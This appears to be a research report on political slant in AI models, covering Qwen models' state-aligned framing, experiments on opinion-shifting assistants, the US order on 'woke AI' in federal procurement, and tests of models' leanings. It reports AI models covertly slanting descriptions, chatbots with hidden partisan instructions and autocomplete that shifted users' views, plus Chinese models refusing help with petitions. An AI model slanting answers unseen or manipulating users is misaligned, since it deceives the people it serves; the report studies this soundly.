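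When Yang and colleagues asked about a subject by name, the models slanted 36.5% of their answers and refused to answer 25.0% of the time, compared with 9.8% and 1.4% when shown a picture of the same subject. The researchers conclude that the slant comes mainly from what the models have learned about the subject from text. But they can't tell how often a model described a picture neutrally only because it didn't recognise the person or event.

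The silhouette results suggest that recognizing an image affects whether the models slant their descriptions of it. They slanted nine of 54 descriptions of a silhouette from the 1989 hunger strike in Beijing, but none of their descriptions of silhouettes of a cat or a child playing.

### Less refusal and more slant in newer Qwen models

The study's most striking result comes from the four Qwen models, which Alibaba released between August 2024 and November 2025.

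| Model | Weights | State-aligned framing | Refusals | Typical length in characters, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | 4.8% | 9.0% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 7.2% | 5.4% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 21.4% | 2.0% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 33.0% | 4.6% | 806 |

Yang and colleagues describe this as censorship moving from a form that users can see to one they can't. Framing increased with every generation in both judges' ratings, by a total factor of 6.9 with Opus and 5.4 with GPT-5.5. Refusals fell overall, but the newest model refused more often than the one before it. Four models are also too few to establish a trend, since even a rise with every generation gives a p-value of 0.083 in the researchers' test, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

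Most of the increase in slanted answers must have come from requests that the first model answered without slant, rather than from requests it refused. Framing rose by 28 percentage points, but the first model refused only 9% of requests. Even if the newest model had slanted its answers to all of those, they would account for less than a third of the rise.

Many of those earlier answers were probably bland descriptions from a model that didn't recognise what the image showed. A newer model that recognises a photograph of Tibetan mourners can say more about it, including more that the Chinese government would approve of. It also writes about four times as much, and a judge can count an answer as slanted because of a single sentence near the end. Some of the increase in slanted answers may come from greater ability and longer answers, and some from a change in political training.

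The models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences from those of changes in training. They turned off the "thinking" mode of Qwen3.5 and GLM, in which a model reasons before it answers, so people who leave it on may get different results. All nine models are small, with 7 to 12 billion weights, so the study doesn't show how Alibaba's largest models or its official chatbot behave.

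China's national standard for generative AI gives developers a reason to replace refusals with slanted answers, since a model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it is supposed to answer about subjects such as China's history and political system. But the timing doesn't fit well, because the largest proportional jump in framing came with Qwen3-VL in September 2025, two months before the standard took effect. Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard, so the company may have prepared early, but the study has no evidence on that.

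### Why slant is hard to measure

Refusals contain recognisable phrases, so a program can count them. Yang and colleagues searched for these phrases and found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers. Even a combination of three automatic methods based on wording and length missed 83.5% of the slanted answers. It missed nearly all the substitutions, because a phrase like "vocational training" is normal in other contexts.

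Researchers therefore need a judge that understands the answer. To check their AI judges, Yang and colleagues had three experts label 200 answers independently. At least two of the experts considered 41 answers slanted. Opus found 18 of these and GPT-5.5 found 19. Opus flagged only three answers that the experts had cleared, and GPT-5.5 flagged only one. The study's percentages are therefore probably too low.

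The comparison between models is misleading if the judge misses a larger share of slanted answers in some models than in others. A judge that missed half of them in every model would still rank the models correctly. In the sample, Opus missed all six slanted answers from the Western models but only 17 of the 35 from the Chinese ones. That would exaggerate the gap between the two groups, which is one reason to prefer GPT-5.5's smaller estimate, although six answers are very few.

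The experts also disagreed with each other. Any two of them gave the same verdict on framing 65% of the time, compared with 97% for refusals. Their rule of thumb, asking whether official state media would need to edit the answer, is useful but still requires judgement. For example, the AI judges are instructed to treat "convicted of inciting subversion" as a neutral report of a court's decision, but some readers would object to repeating such a verdict without mentioning that the trial was political.

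It can also be hard to distinguish slant from ignorance. When asked about a photograph of tanks near Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Qwen2-VL described a military parade with "a sense of grandeur and national pride". Yang and colleagues present this as a substitution that favours the state. But Qwen2-VL is one of the oldest and smallest models in the study, and it may have guessed from the tanks and the wide avenue. Its training text probably made that guess more likely, but we can't tell from the answer alone whether anyone intended it.

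Tests of American models suggest that AI judges may have political leanings of their own. Yang and colleagues reproduce descriptions of six photographs by Opus, their judge, and argue that the descriptions' accuracy shows it isn't adding slant. The descriptions do mention the facts that the Chinese models left out, but six selected examples can't rule out a leaning on other subjects, and a judge will tend to rate descriptions like its own favorably.

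The problem extends beyond China. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had three AI judges label answers to real users' political questions as conservative, liberal or neutral. The AI judges' agreement scored 0.38, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a departure from neutrality, which has no clear definition. Instead, they compare a model's positions with those of voters, judges and members of Congress.

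Studies of slant still need a baseline to compare answers with, and each baseline has a weakness. Qiu and colleagues used another DeepSeek model. Yang and colleagues used a list of facts, which works well for the date of a protest but less well for its cause. An experiment described below used a neutral chatbot, which also influenced people's opinions.

### What slanted assistants do to people's opinions

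A slanted answer matters more if it changes what people think. The most covert method researchers have tested is a writing assistant that suggests how to finish a sentence. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues had 2,582 people write about public issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

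A survey afterwards showed that the participants' opinions had moved towards the assistant's. According to Scientific American, most participants didn't think the suggestions were biased or realise their own views had changed. Many people already use such assistants. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci says they offer suggestions in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

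Chatbots can also influence decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to divide a city's remaining budget among four areas, discuss their choices with a chatbot and then revise them. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by an average of 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

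Participants who recognised the bias shifted about as much as those who didn't. Participants who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less. These are only correlations, because the researchers couldn't randomly decide who would notice.

In a second task, Fisher and colleagues asked people for opinions on little-known subjects, such as a wildlife law from 1900. The biased chatbots often shifted the opinions of people in both parties. But on subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also made both groups more favourable. So a chatbot without a deliberate slant can still change opinions, perhaps just by explaining what a policy is for.

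The best evidence of a limit comes from a newer experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, in which 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after talking with a chatbot for three minutes. For each issue, the researchers chose models that had leaned furthest left or right in earlier tests. They told some of these models to argue for their side and the others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

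The models instructed to argue moved people's positions 10.6 percentage points more than the models without those instructions. The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 points), and the result rules out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to consider meaningful.

So a model that leans to one side on a questionnaire won't necessarily influence its users, at least in a three-minute conversation about a familiar issue. Deliberate advocacy does influence them. State-aligned framing is in between, since it promotes a position but presents it as description. None of these experiments tested that kind of answer, and they dealt mainly with American politics, on which many participants already had opinions. Someone who has never heard of the shooting at Vell has no earlier opinion and might be easier to mislead. The experiments also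 measured opinions soon after the conversation, so they don't show how long the effects last.

### When warnings help

Warnings didn't work in the autocomplete experiments. The researchers told some participants beforehand, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased, and Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a warning did work. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change people's opinions about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some participants first read a short notice that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The notice reduced the shift in opinion by about 48% (give or take roughly 11 percentage points), which was about 2 points on a scale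 from 0 to 100.

Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no significant benefit beyond that of a general notice. The notice also did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. This is encouraging because a general notice is much easier to provide than an accurate description of each model's slant.

The two studies may have reached different results because the tasks differ. Someone talking to a chatbot can recognise an argument and resist it. Autocomplete presents the argument as a possible continuation of the person's own sentence, with no opponent to disagree with. If that is the reason, a warning may protect people less from a slanted description of a photograph than from a chatbot that openly argues.

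Warnings can also make people distrust accurate answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 people in which a chatbot tried to correct misconceptions. When the researchers told participants that the chatbot was biased against their party, it persuaded them less. The effect was strong on four subjects and close to zero on two. A government could exploit this by accusing every foreign chatbot of bias. A provider that had slanted its chatbot would also have little reason to warn its users.

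### Whether refusals or slanted answers do more harm

Refusals can do more harm than slanted answers in several situations, though slant is usually considered worse because users can't see it and so can't work around it. Yang and colleagues make the case that slant is worse, and the autocomplete experiments support the claim that users don't notice it.

Refusing can be worse than giving a slanted answer when the user needs help with a task. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused most political requests set in China, including many for help with organising a petition or strike. Someone who can't get a petition translated or drafted has lost practical help, even if the model was open about refusing. A slanted account of an earlier protest wouldn't prevent anyone from organising a new one.

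Refusals also give the user less information than slanted answers do. When Yang and colleagues showed Qwen3.5 a photograph of a march in memory of Tibetans who had set themselves on fire, the model accurately described the placards and the names of the dead in about 900 characters. It then blamed the deaths on the "Dalai clique" and called the march separatist propaganda. A sceptical reader could look up the names, but a less sceptical one might find the ending more believable because everything before it was true.

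The main advantage of a refusal is that the user can look elsewhere, but this only helps users who have access to other sources. In the surveys Roberts cites, very few urban Chinese residents got past the Great Firewall. For most of the others, a refusal may end the search. It may also frighten them, especially if it includes an instruction to report what they have seen, as Qwen3-VL's answer about the bridge banners did.

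Slanted answers are probably more dangerous than refusals for people with free access to other sources, particularly on subjects they know little about. If a model refuses to answer, they can find the answer elsewhere in a minute, but they won't look if they think they already have a good one. This applies to most users of Chinese open-weight models outside China. Refusals may matter more for users inside China who want to do something the government discourages.

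Slanted answers also suit ideological capture better than refusals do. A chatbot that keeps declining political questions soon loses credibility as a general-purpose tool, while one that answers everything fluently can keep it. Customers who compare models by how often they refuse may even prefer a model that slants its answers instead. They would rate Qwen3.5 above Qwen2-VL because it refused about half as often, even though it slanted nearly seven times as many of its answers.

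## The US order against "woke AI" in federal procurement

Executive Order 14319, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, is the main American rule on the politics of AI models. It applies only to models that the federal government buys, whereas China's rules on core socialist values apply to almost any chatbot offered to the public. The order gives agencies two principles to enforce but no way to check whether a model follows them, and agencies have since written quite different versions of the principles into their contracts.

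### The order and its two principles

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), starts from the claim that ideologies built into AI models can distort their answers. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies. DEI refers to policies meant to give women and minorities fair treatment and better representation.

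The order gives three examples without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, Vikings and America's founders, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third said that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

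The order's account of DEI in AI includes racial discrimination and the suppression of facts about race or sex, which are faults on almost any view. It also includes the "incorporation" of concepts Americans disagree about, such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". A model can't explain that disagreement without using these concepts. Since the order doesn't define "incorporation", a vendor can't tell whether a model may describe systemic racism if it doesn't present the concept as fact.

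The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes this passage as a ban on AI models that incorporate or promote such concepts. That goes further than the order's text, which lists the concepts in the findings that explain its purpose. The binding part covers only what agencies buy.

Under the binding part of the order, agencies may buy only language models developed according to the two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

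The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI." It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user."

The exception for prompted judgements is easy to apply. A model may, for example, write the best case against a carbon tax if an official asks for it. The exception for "readily accessible" judgements is vaguer, but a later passage of the order lets vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A vendor that instructed its model to favour free markets might satisfy the ban on built-in judgements by publishing the instruction, but not if it hid it. Even if published,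 the instruction could still breach the requirement that the model be a neutral tool, which has no such exception.

The ban covers only judgements that developers build in "intentionally", so it doesn't apply to a lean that a model picked up from its training data without anyone choosing it. But it could apply to a developer's attempt to correct that lean, because retraining a model towards some idea of the centre is a deliberate choice.

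### What vendors have to disclose

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, 120 days to write instructions for agencies. OMB director Russell Vought issued them three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memo M-26-04. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI" from the second.

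Whenever an agency invites bids for a language model, it has to request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials, guides or similar help for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An email inbox is enough for the last item, and the others are documents that developers usually write for all their customers. An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, may ask about the system prompt, the filters, the training steps that affect accuracy, and the vendor's own tests for bias. It may also ask resellers what they have changed in another company's model. The memo discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights.

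Two of the optional questions concern foreign influence. An agency may ask which parts of the training took place abroad and whether anyone modified the model to comply with rules from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government." A company selling a product built on Qwen would have to find out what Alibaba did to satisfy the Chinese regulator, and it might have to answer that it doesn't know. The wording also covers changes made to comply with European law and, read literally, with the laws of American states.

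Agencies must make the disclosure requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the order, the vendor then pays to take the model out of service. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. They should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can. It also exempts models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, but calls for some checking before use. The order has no expiry date, but the memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

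The memo does not explain how agencies should decide whether a model is neutral. It mentions pairs of prompts on political topics as one method a vendor might have used, but unlike China's national standard, it has no question bank or pass mark. An American vendor can meet the memo's minimum requirements by handing over documents, regardless of the model's political leanings, unless a user complains or the agency decides to look further.

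### Three agencies, three versions of neutrality

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an 8 May letter to its contracting officers, contains a contract clause under which a model may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless the user asks for a particular perspective. This standard depends on how the model behaves, so even an unintended bias would breach it.

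Read literally, the clause also protects false viewpoints. A model that tells users vaccines don't cause autism disfavours a viewpoint, yet the same clause requires factual and accurate answers. The text gives officials no guidance on which requirement takes priority.

Vendors have to test for ideological and demographic bias, using test sets that the government defines or approves, and re-verify every year that the model complies. They must correct any systematic bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in evaluations that affect future bids, or end the contract. For now, the letter doesn't apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's facilities, including most of its national laboratories, because the department hasn't worked out how to apply the policy to research.

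The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, started with a stricter text and then removed most of it. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft clause it circulated in March, again listed DEI as a dogma. It also banned intentional ideological judgements even when the user had asked for them or could easily see them, which the order had allowed.

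The draft let the government test a model at any time, without revealing the questions or the method, to check for "unsolicited ideological content" among other things. Secrecy is useful because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. But a vendor penalized for failing a test it can't see is in much the same position as the Chinese platforms described earlier, and its safest course is to remove anything an official might dislike.

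On 17 June GSA published a revised draft and asked for comments. The new version focused on protecting government data, but Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* notes that it still required models to be "developed and monitored" in accordance with the principles. GSA received more than 75 comments, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

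Many of the objections concerned who would be responsible for a model's politics. Federal agencies often buy AI from resellers, or from companies that build another developer's model into their own product. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that such companies can't "guarantee model neutrality". The draft clause gave these companies 30 days to certify whether a model had been configured to comply with foreign rules, information that developers typically don't share with their customers.

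Palantir, which sells data software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the rule would in effect exclude open-weight models whose publishers have no dealings with the government, because those publishers couldn't accept the obligations. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts to follow the principles.

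GSA accepted much of this. At the end of September it issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, which let contracting officers use it immediately and made it effective on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause no longer bans partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis.

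Some of the earlier text remains. The government may still test for unsolicited ideological content. It can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Contractors must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. On request, they must also document how they test for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles.

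GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

The Pentagon moved in the opposite direction one day after GSA's clause took effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that states that compliance with the order is mandatory and supplies standard wording for bids and contracts. The armed services and other parts of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so two Pentagon offices could set different requirements for the same model.

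| Document | What the model or vendor has to do | How the government checks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Avoid favouring "dogmas such as DEI"; no hidden, intentional partisan judgements | Left to OMB |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | The same, without the mention of DEI | Vendor's documents |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Favour no party, ideology or viewpoint by default | Vendor's tests, re-verified every year |
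| GSA draft, March 2026 | Avoid favouring DEI; no intentional partisan judgements at all | Government tests that can stay secret |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | Vendor's documents; government tests |
| Pentagon guidance, October 2026 | Follow both principles | Vendor's documents, with wording that each office can adapt |

Neither Will's report on the new clause nor Harper's on the Pentagon guidance mentions a vendor that has lost a contract over the principles. GSA has also reduced what a vendor must pay toward removing the model if an agency ends a contract for cause, capping it at 25% of the value of the order concerned.

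The government's separate dispute with Anthropic concerns what customers may do with a model and has little to do with the model's political opinions. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that in early 2026 the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon had reportedly demanded the right to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A model can have or lack such limits whether it is politically neutral or partisan. GSA's March draft covered neutrality and permitted uses in separate paragraphs. It demanded a licence for any lawful government purpose and barred models from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

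### Do American models lean left?

The administration's case is stronger if the models on sale favour one side. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested this for the *Washington Post* eleven months after the order. He based the test on work by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had written more than two dozen political questions that people might ask a chatbot. The *Post* recorded whether each answer presented left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

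The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, and only right-leaning arguments on one. Walla's *ChatGPT מציג עמדות המזוהות עם השמאל ב-80% מהתשובות* (2026), an Israeli news report on the test, reports ChatGPT's left-leaning share as 80%. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok, which its owner Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, also cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

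Vivek (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* that the test also covered Claude, DeepSeek and Arya. Schorr (2026) sums up the result in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* by saying that they all lean left. The word "huge" in that title fits ChatGPT's score much better than Gemini's.

The *Post*'s method counts arguments, so it treats a one-sided answer as slanted whatever the evidence is. That seems reasonable for questions of values, such as whether the death penalty is just. But when the answer depends on a fact that one party dislikes, the order's first principle calls for a one-sided answer, which the *Post*'s method would count as a lean. The test also has so few questions that each one moves a model's score by three or four percentage points. The *Post* disclosed that it has a content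 partnership with OpenAI, which evidently didn't lead to a favorable result for ChatGPT.

The companies' own tests give more flattering results. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan. An AI model checked the answers for five faults, such as expressing political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. The 0.01% figure includes answers on nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and homework, so it can't be compared with the *Post*'s, which covers only political questions.

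Anthropic published its own test a month later. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same help on opposite sides of an issue, such as essays for and against stricter gun laws. A model fails a pair if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few hedged sentences for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs, compared with 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. A Claude model judged the responses, though Anthropic also tried other judges and published the test so that others could repeat it.

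Grok could do well on Anthropic's test and still lean left on the *Post*'s because Anthropic's prompt pairs measure how a model treats people who have already chosen a side, while the *Post* looked at which arguments a model offers when nobody has asked for either side. The tests were also months apart, and companies update their models often. The *Post*'s kind of test is closer to the order's purpose, since the order permits judgements that the user has prompted and mainly targets those the user hasn't. But prompt pairs are the only method of testing for political bias that OMB's memo gives as an example, so a vendor could submit excellent results from such a test for a model that regularly volunteers one side's arguments.

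### Does the order remove an ideology or reward one?

The administration presents the order as removing something developers added. On this view, when a model depicts the Pope as a woman because its developers wanted more diverse pictures, they have given up accuracy for a social aim, and an agency that relies on the model will get wrong answers. The government isn't asking for conservative answers, and the ban on partisan judgements covers both parties. Developers can still sell whatever they like to other customers.

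The evidence partly supports the order's findings. Rozado, the *Post* and several academic studies have found a left lean in most of the models they tested. But the order's findings attribute the lean to deliberate choices, while much of it seems to come from ordinary training data and from goals such as harmlessness. The pictures of the Pope and the Vikings are a better example of a deliberate choice than a model's opinions on tax.

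Critics object that the order names only one ideology. It calls DEI a dogma and gives no example from the right. Under the order, incorporating the concept of systemic racism can count as a fault in a model, but the order doesn't mention models that dismiss the concept. If models can err in either direction and the order names only one, a vendor that wants to keep its contracts will correct only for that one. Schaul notes that the order made Democrats fear AI would start tilting to the right.

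Those fears hadn't come true by June 2026, at least in the models the *Post* tested. This is weak evidence about the order's effect, because the *Post* had no comparable test from before July 2025, and the requirement that agencies write the principles into contracts was only about six months old.

Some people who accept testing for bias still worry that the terms are vague. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the government should evaluate models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears officials could use the phrase to label some content ideological and refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks even the new wording about objectivity could let an official "force the hand of a vendor", though he considers it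 much less open to political misuse than the earlier drafts.

When GSA removed most of the language on the principles, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah". She thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and contractually. GSA can't remove much more while the order stands, because it requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles.

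Whether the order rewards an ideology therefore depends a good deal on who applies it. An agency that only collects four documents rewards no ideology, but one that tests models with secret questions written by political appointees could reward whatever those appointees believe. A later administration could use the same power to look for a different dogma. The critics have more reason to worry about the March draft than about the clause that GSA adopted. Whether the Pentagon's templates justify the same worry depends on how they are adapted.

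### Buying versus regulating

The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market, but that it is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice truth to ideology. This distinction is the order's main constitutional defence, because the First Amendment restricts the government much more as a regulator than as a customer.

A law requiring every chatbot to be neutral would probably be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on how social media platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that government may not interfere with private speech to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. That reasoning would apply to chatbots if courts treat a model's answers as its developer's speech.

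The government can be choosier as a customer than as a regulator. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let it fund family planning projects while forbidding them to counsel patients about abortion. Similarly, an agency that puts a chatbot on its website can presumably decide what the chatbot tells the public, just as it edits its own leaflets. Vague standards are also less of a problem in procurement. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court accepted a loose standard of decency for arts grants, partly because vagueness does less harm when the government is awarding money than when it is punishing people.

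However, the law limits how the government can use its spending to influence speech. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a rubbish hauler who had criticised the county board, protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their opinions. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may define what its money pays for, but it may not use that money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

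For a language model, that boundary depends on where the vendor makes the change. If the vendor adds a system prompt to the version it sells to the government, the condition affects only what the government bought. OMB's memo allows for this by listing customisable system instructions among the controls a vendor can offer, as did GSA's March draft by providing for testing models "as deployed and configured for government users".

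The order refers to models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests training. A system prompt may not remove a model's lean on every subject, since prompting shifted GPT-4.1 on fewer subjects than fine-tuning did in Graham and colleagues' experiment. A vendor that has to pass the Energy Department's yearly check might therefore retrain its model. Maintaining separate weights for the government costs money, so the vendor would have a reason to give the retrained model to all its customers. If it did, the public would get answers shaped by a procurement rule.

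Critics could argue that this is the kind of outside effect the Court rejected in 2013. The government could reply that nobody forced the vendor to use one model for everyone, and that the order doesn't require a company to profess any belief. The government's argument seems stronger as long as agencies apply the principles evenly. A company that lost a contract because officials disliked its public statements would have a better claim under *Umbehr*. But it would have to show that the statements were the reason, and an agency with a secret test could answer that the model had failed the test.

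## Telling correction from ideological capture

A developer who replaces a model's preferences uses the same training procedure whether the new preferences come from a citizens' assembly or a ministry. The difference between correction and capture therefore has to lie in the new preferences themselves and in how people chose and imposed them. The people involved rarely agree on these points, as the dispute over the American order shows.

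### Six tests

Six questions help to sort the cases, and most of them don't depend on whether the installed values are good ones:

- Who chose the target?
- Do users know about it?
- Does it concern facts or evaluations?
- Can users switch to a model without it?
- Can the people affected contest it?
- Would its supporters accept the same power in their opponents' hands?

The other questions matter more or less depending on whether an edit changes a factual claim or an evaluation. Whether soldiers shot dockworkers at Vell is a question of fact. If a model gets it wrong, even Norland's ministry may correct it, and the correction is no worse for its source. Whether the strike was justified is an evaluation that no one can look up, so it matters much more who decides the model's answer.

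The question about opponents resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment about what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to argue for treating political sides symmetrically, because people behind the veil can't tailor the rules to their own advantage.

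The table applies the tests to the simulated citizen assembly that Mazeika and colleagues used as a target, to China's core socialist values, and to the American order.

| Test | Citizen assembly | Core socialist values | US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose? | Researchers, who had a language model cast the votes | China's leadership; companies work out the details | An elected president; agencies write the contract terms |
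| Do users know? | The method and prompts are public | The rules are public, but slanted answers carry no notice | The order is public; vendors' documents go to agencies |
| Facts or evaluations? | Mostly evaluations | Both | Both |
| Can users switch? | Yes | Hardly, inside China | Yes, except on an agency's own chatbot |
| Can people contest it? | No formal way, but anyone can change the experiment | Hardly | Through elections, public comments and some lawsuits |
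| Acceptable from opponents? | Perhaps, if both parties could check the prompts | Not inside China | Doubtful while it names only DEI |

### Where the tests disagree

The American order does better than the assembly on who chose the values, because voters elected the president but not the researchers. However, a president has an interest in what chatbots tell people about the government. The researchers had no comparable stake, and nobody has to use their model.

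Under China's rules, users are least able to switch models or contest the values built into them. The rules cover almost every public chatbot in the country, few people get past the Great Firewall, and voters can't replace the leaders who set the values. The rules are more open than the American ones in one respect, because China's national standard sets pass marks, while the American memo leaves vendors to guess how an agency will recognise a neutral model. This helps companies more than users, who aren't told when an answer follows an official line.

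Americans can contest the order, but ordinary users have the weakest means of doing so. The order's final provisions give nobody a right they could enforce against the government. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that a complaint about a biased answer goes to the vendor, which decides whether to change anything. Companies and trade groups had more success when they objected to GSA's draft clause.

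Facts and evaluations are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Whether lenders turn down black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances is a factual question. Whether to call the result "systemic racism" is partly an evaluation, and the order includes that concept in its account of DEI without separating the evaluation from the facts. The claim that Taiwan has always been part of China also mixes the two, since it is phrased as history but implies who should govern the island today.

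If a Democratic president banned models that favour "dogmas such as Christian nationalism" and listed the concepts that count, anyone who objected to that order but supports the existing one would be defending a particular result. The version in OMB's memo, which leaves out DEI, passes this test about opponents more easily.

Enforcement matters as much as wording. According to Hickok, a coalition that included her own organisation warned OMB that Grok violates the order's principles, citing Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a military platform with more than three million users. No vendor is known to have lost a contract over the principles, but the expansion would be strong evidence of favouritism if officials had punished other vendors for less.

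A defender of China's rules could pass the test between states by accepting that every other government may do the same on its own territory. The test can't be applied between parties inside China, because no opposition party could gain that power.

### Russia's values assessment

Russia combines elements of both systems. Its Federal Law No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026 covers only large foundation models, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). A developer can seek "sovereign" or "national" status for such a model. The model must then pass an assessment against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" (Kuteynikov and Popovets, *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, 2026).

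A presidential decree already lists these values, and officials plan to turn the list into a benchmark. Under the proposed scheme, accredited laboratories would question the model and try to bypass its safeguards, and the Ministry of Digital Development would make the final decision. The ministry is drafting the procedure with the FSB, Russia's security service. *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (Samusenko, 2026) quotes a presidential official who confirmed in October that work on the detailed rules was continuing.

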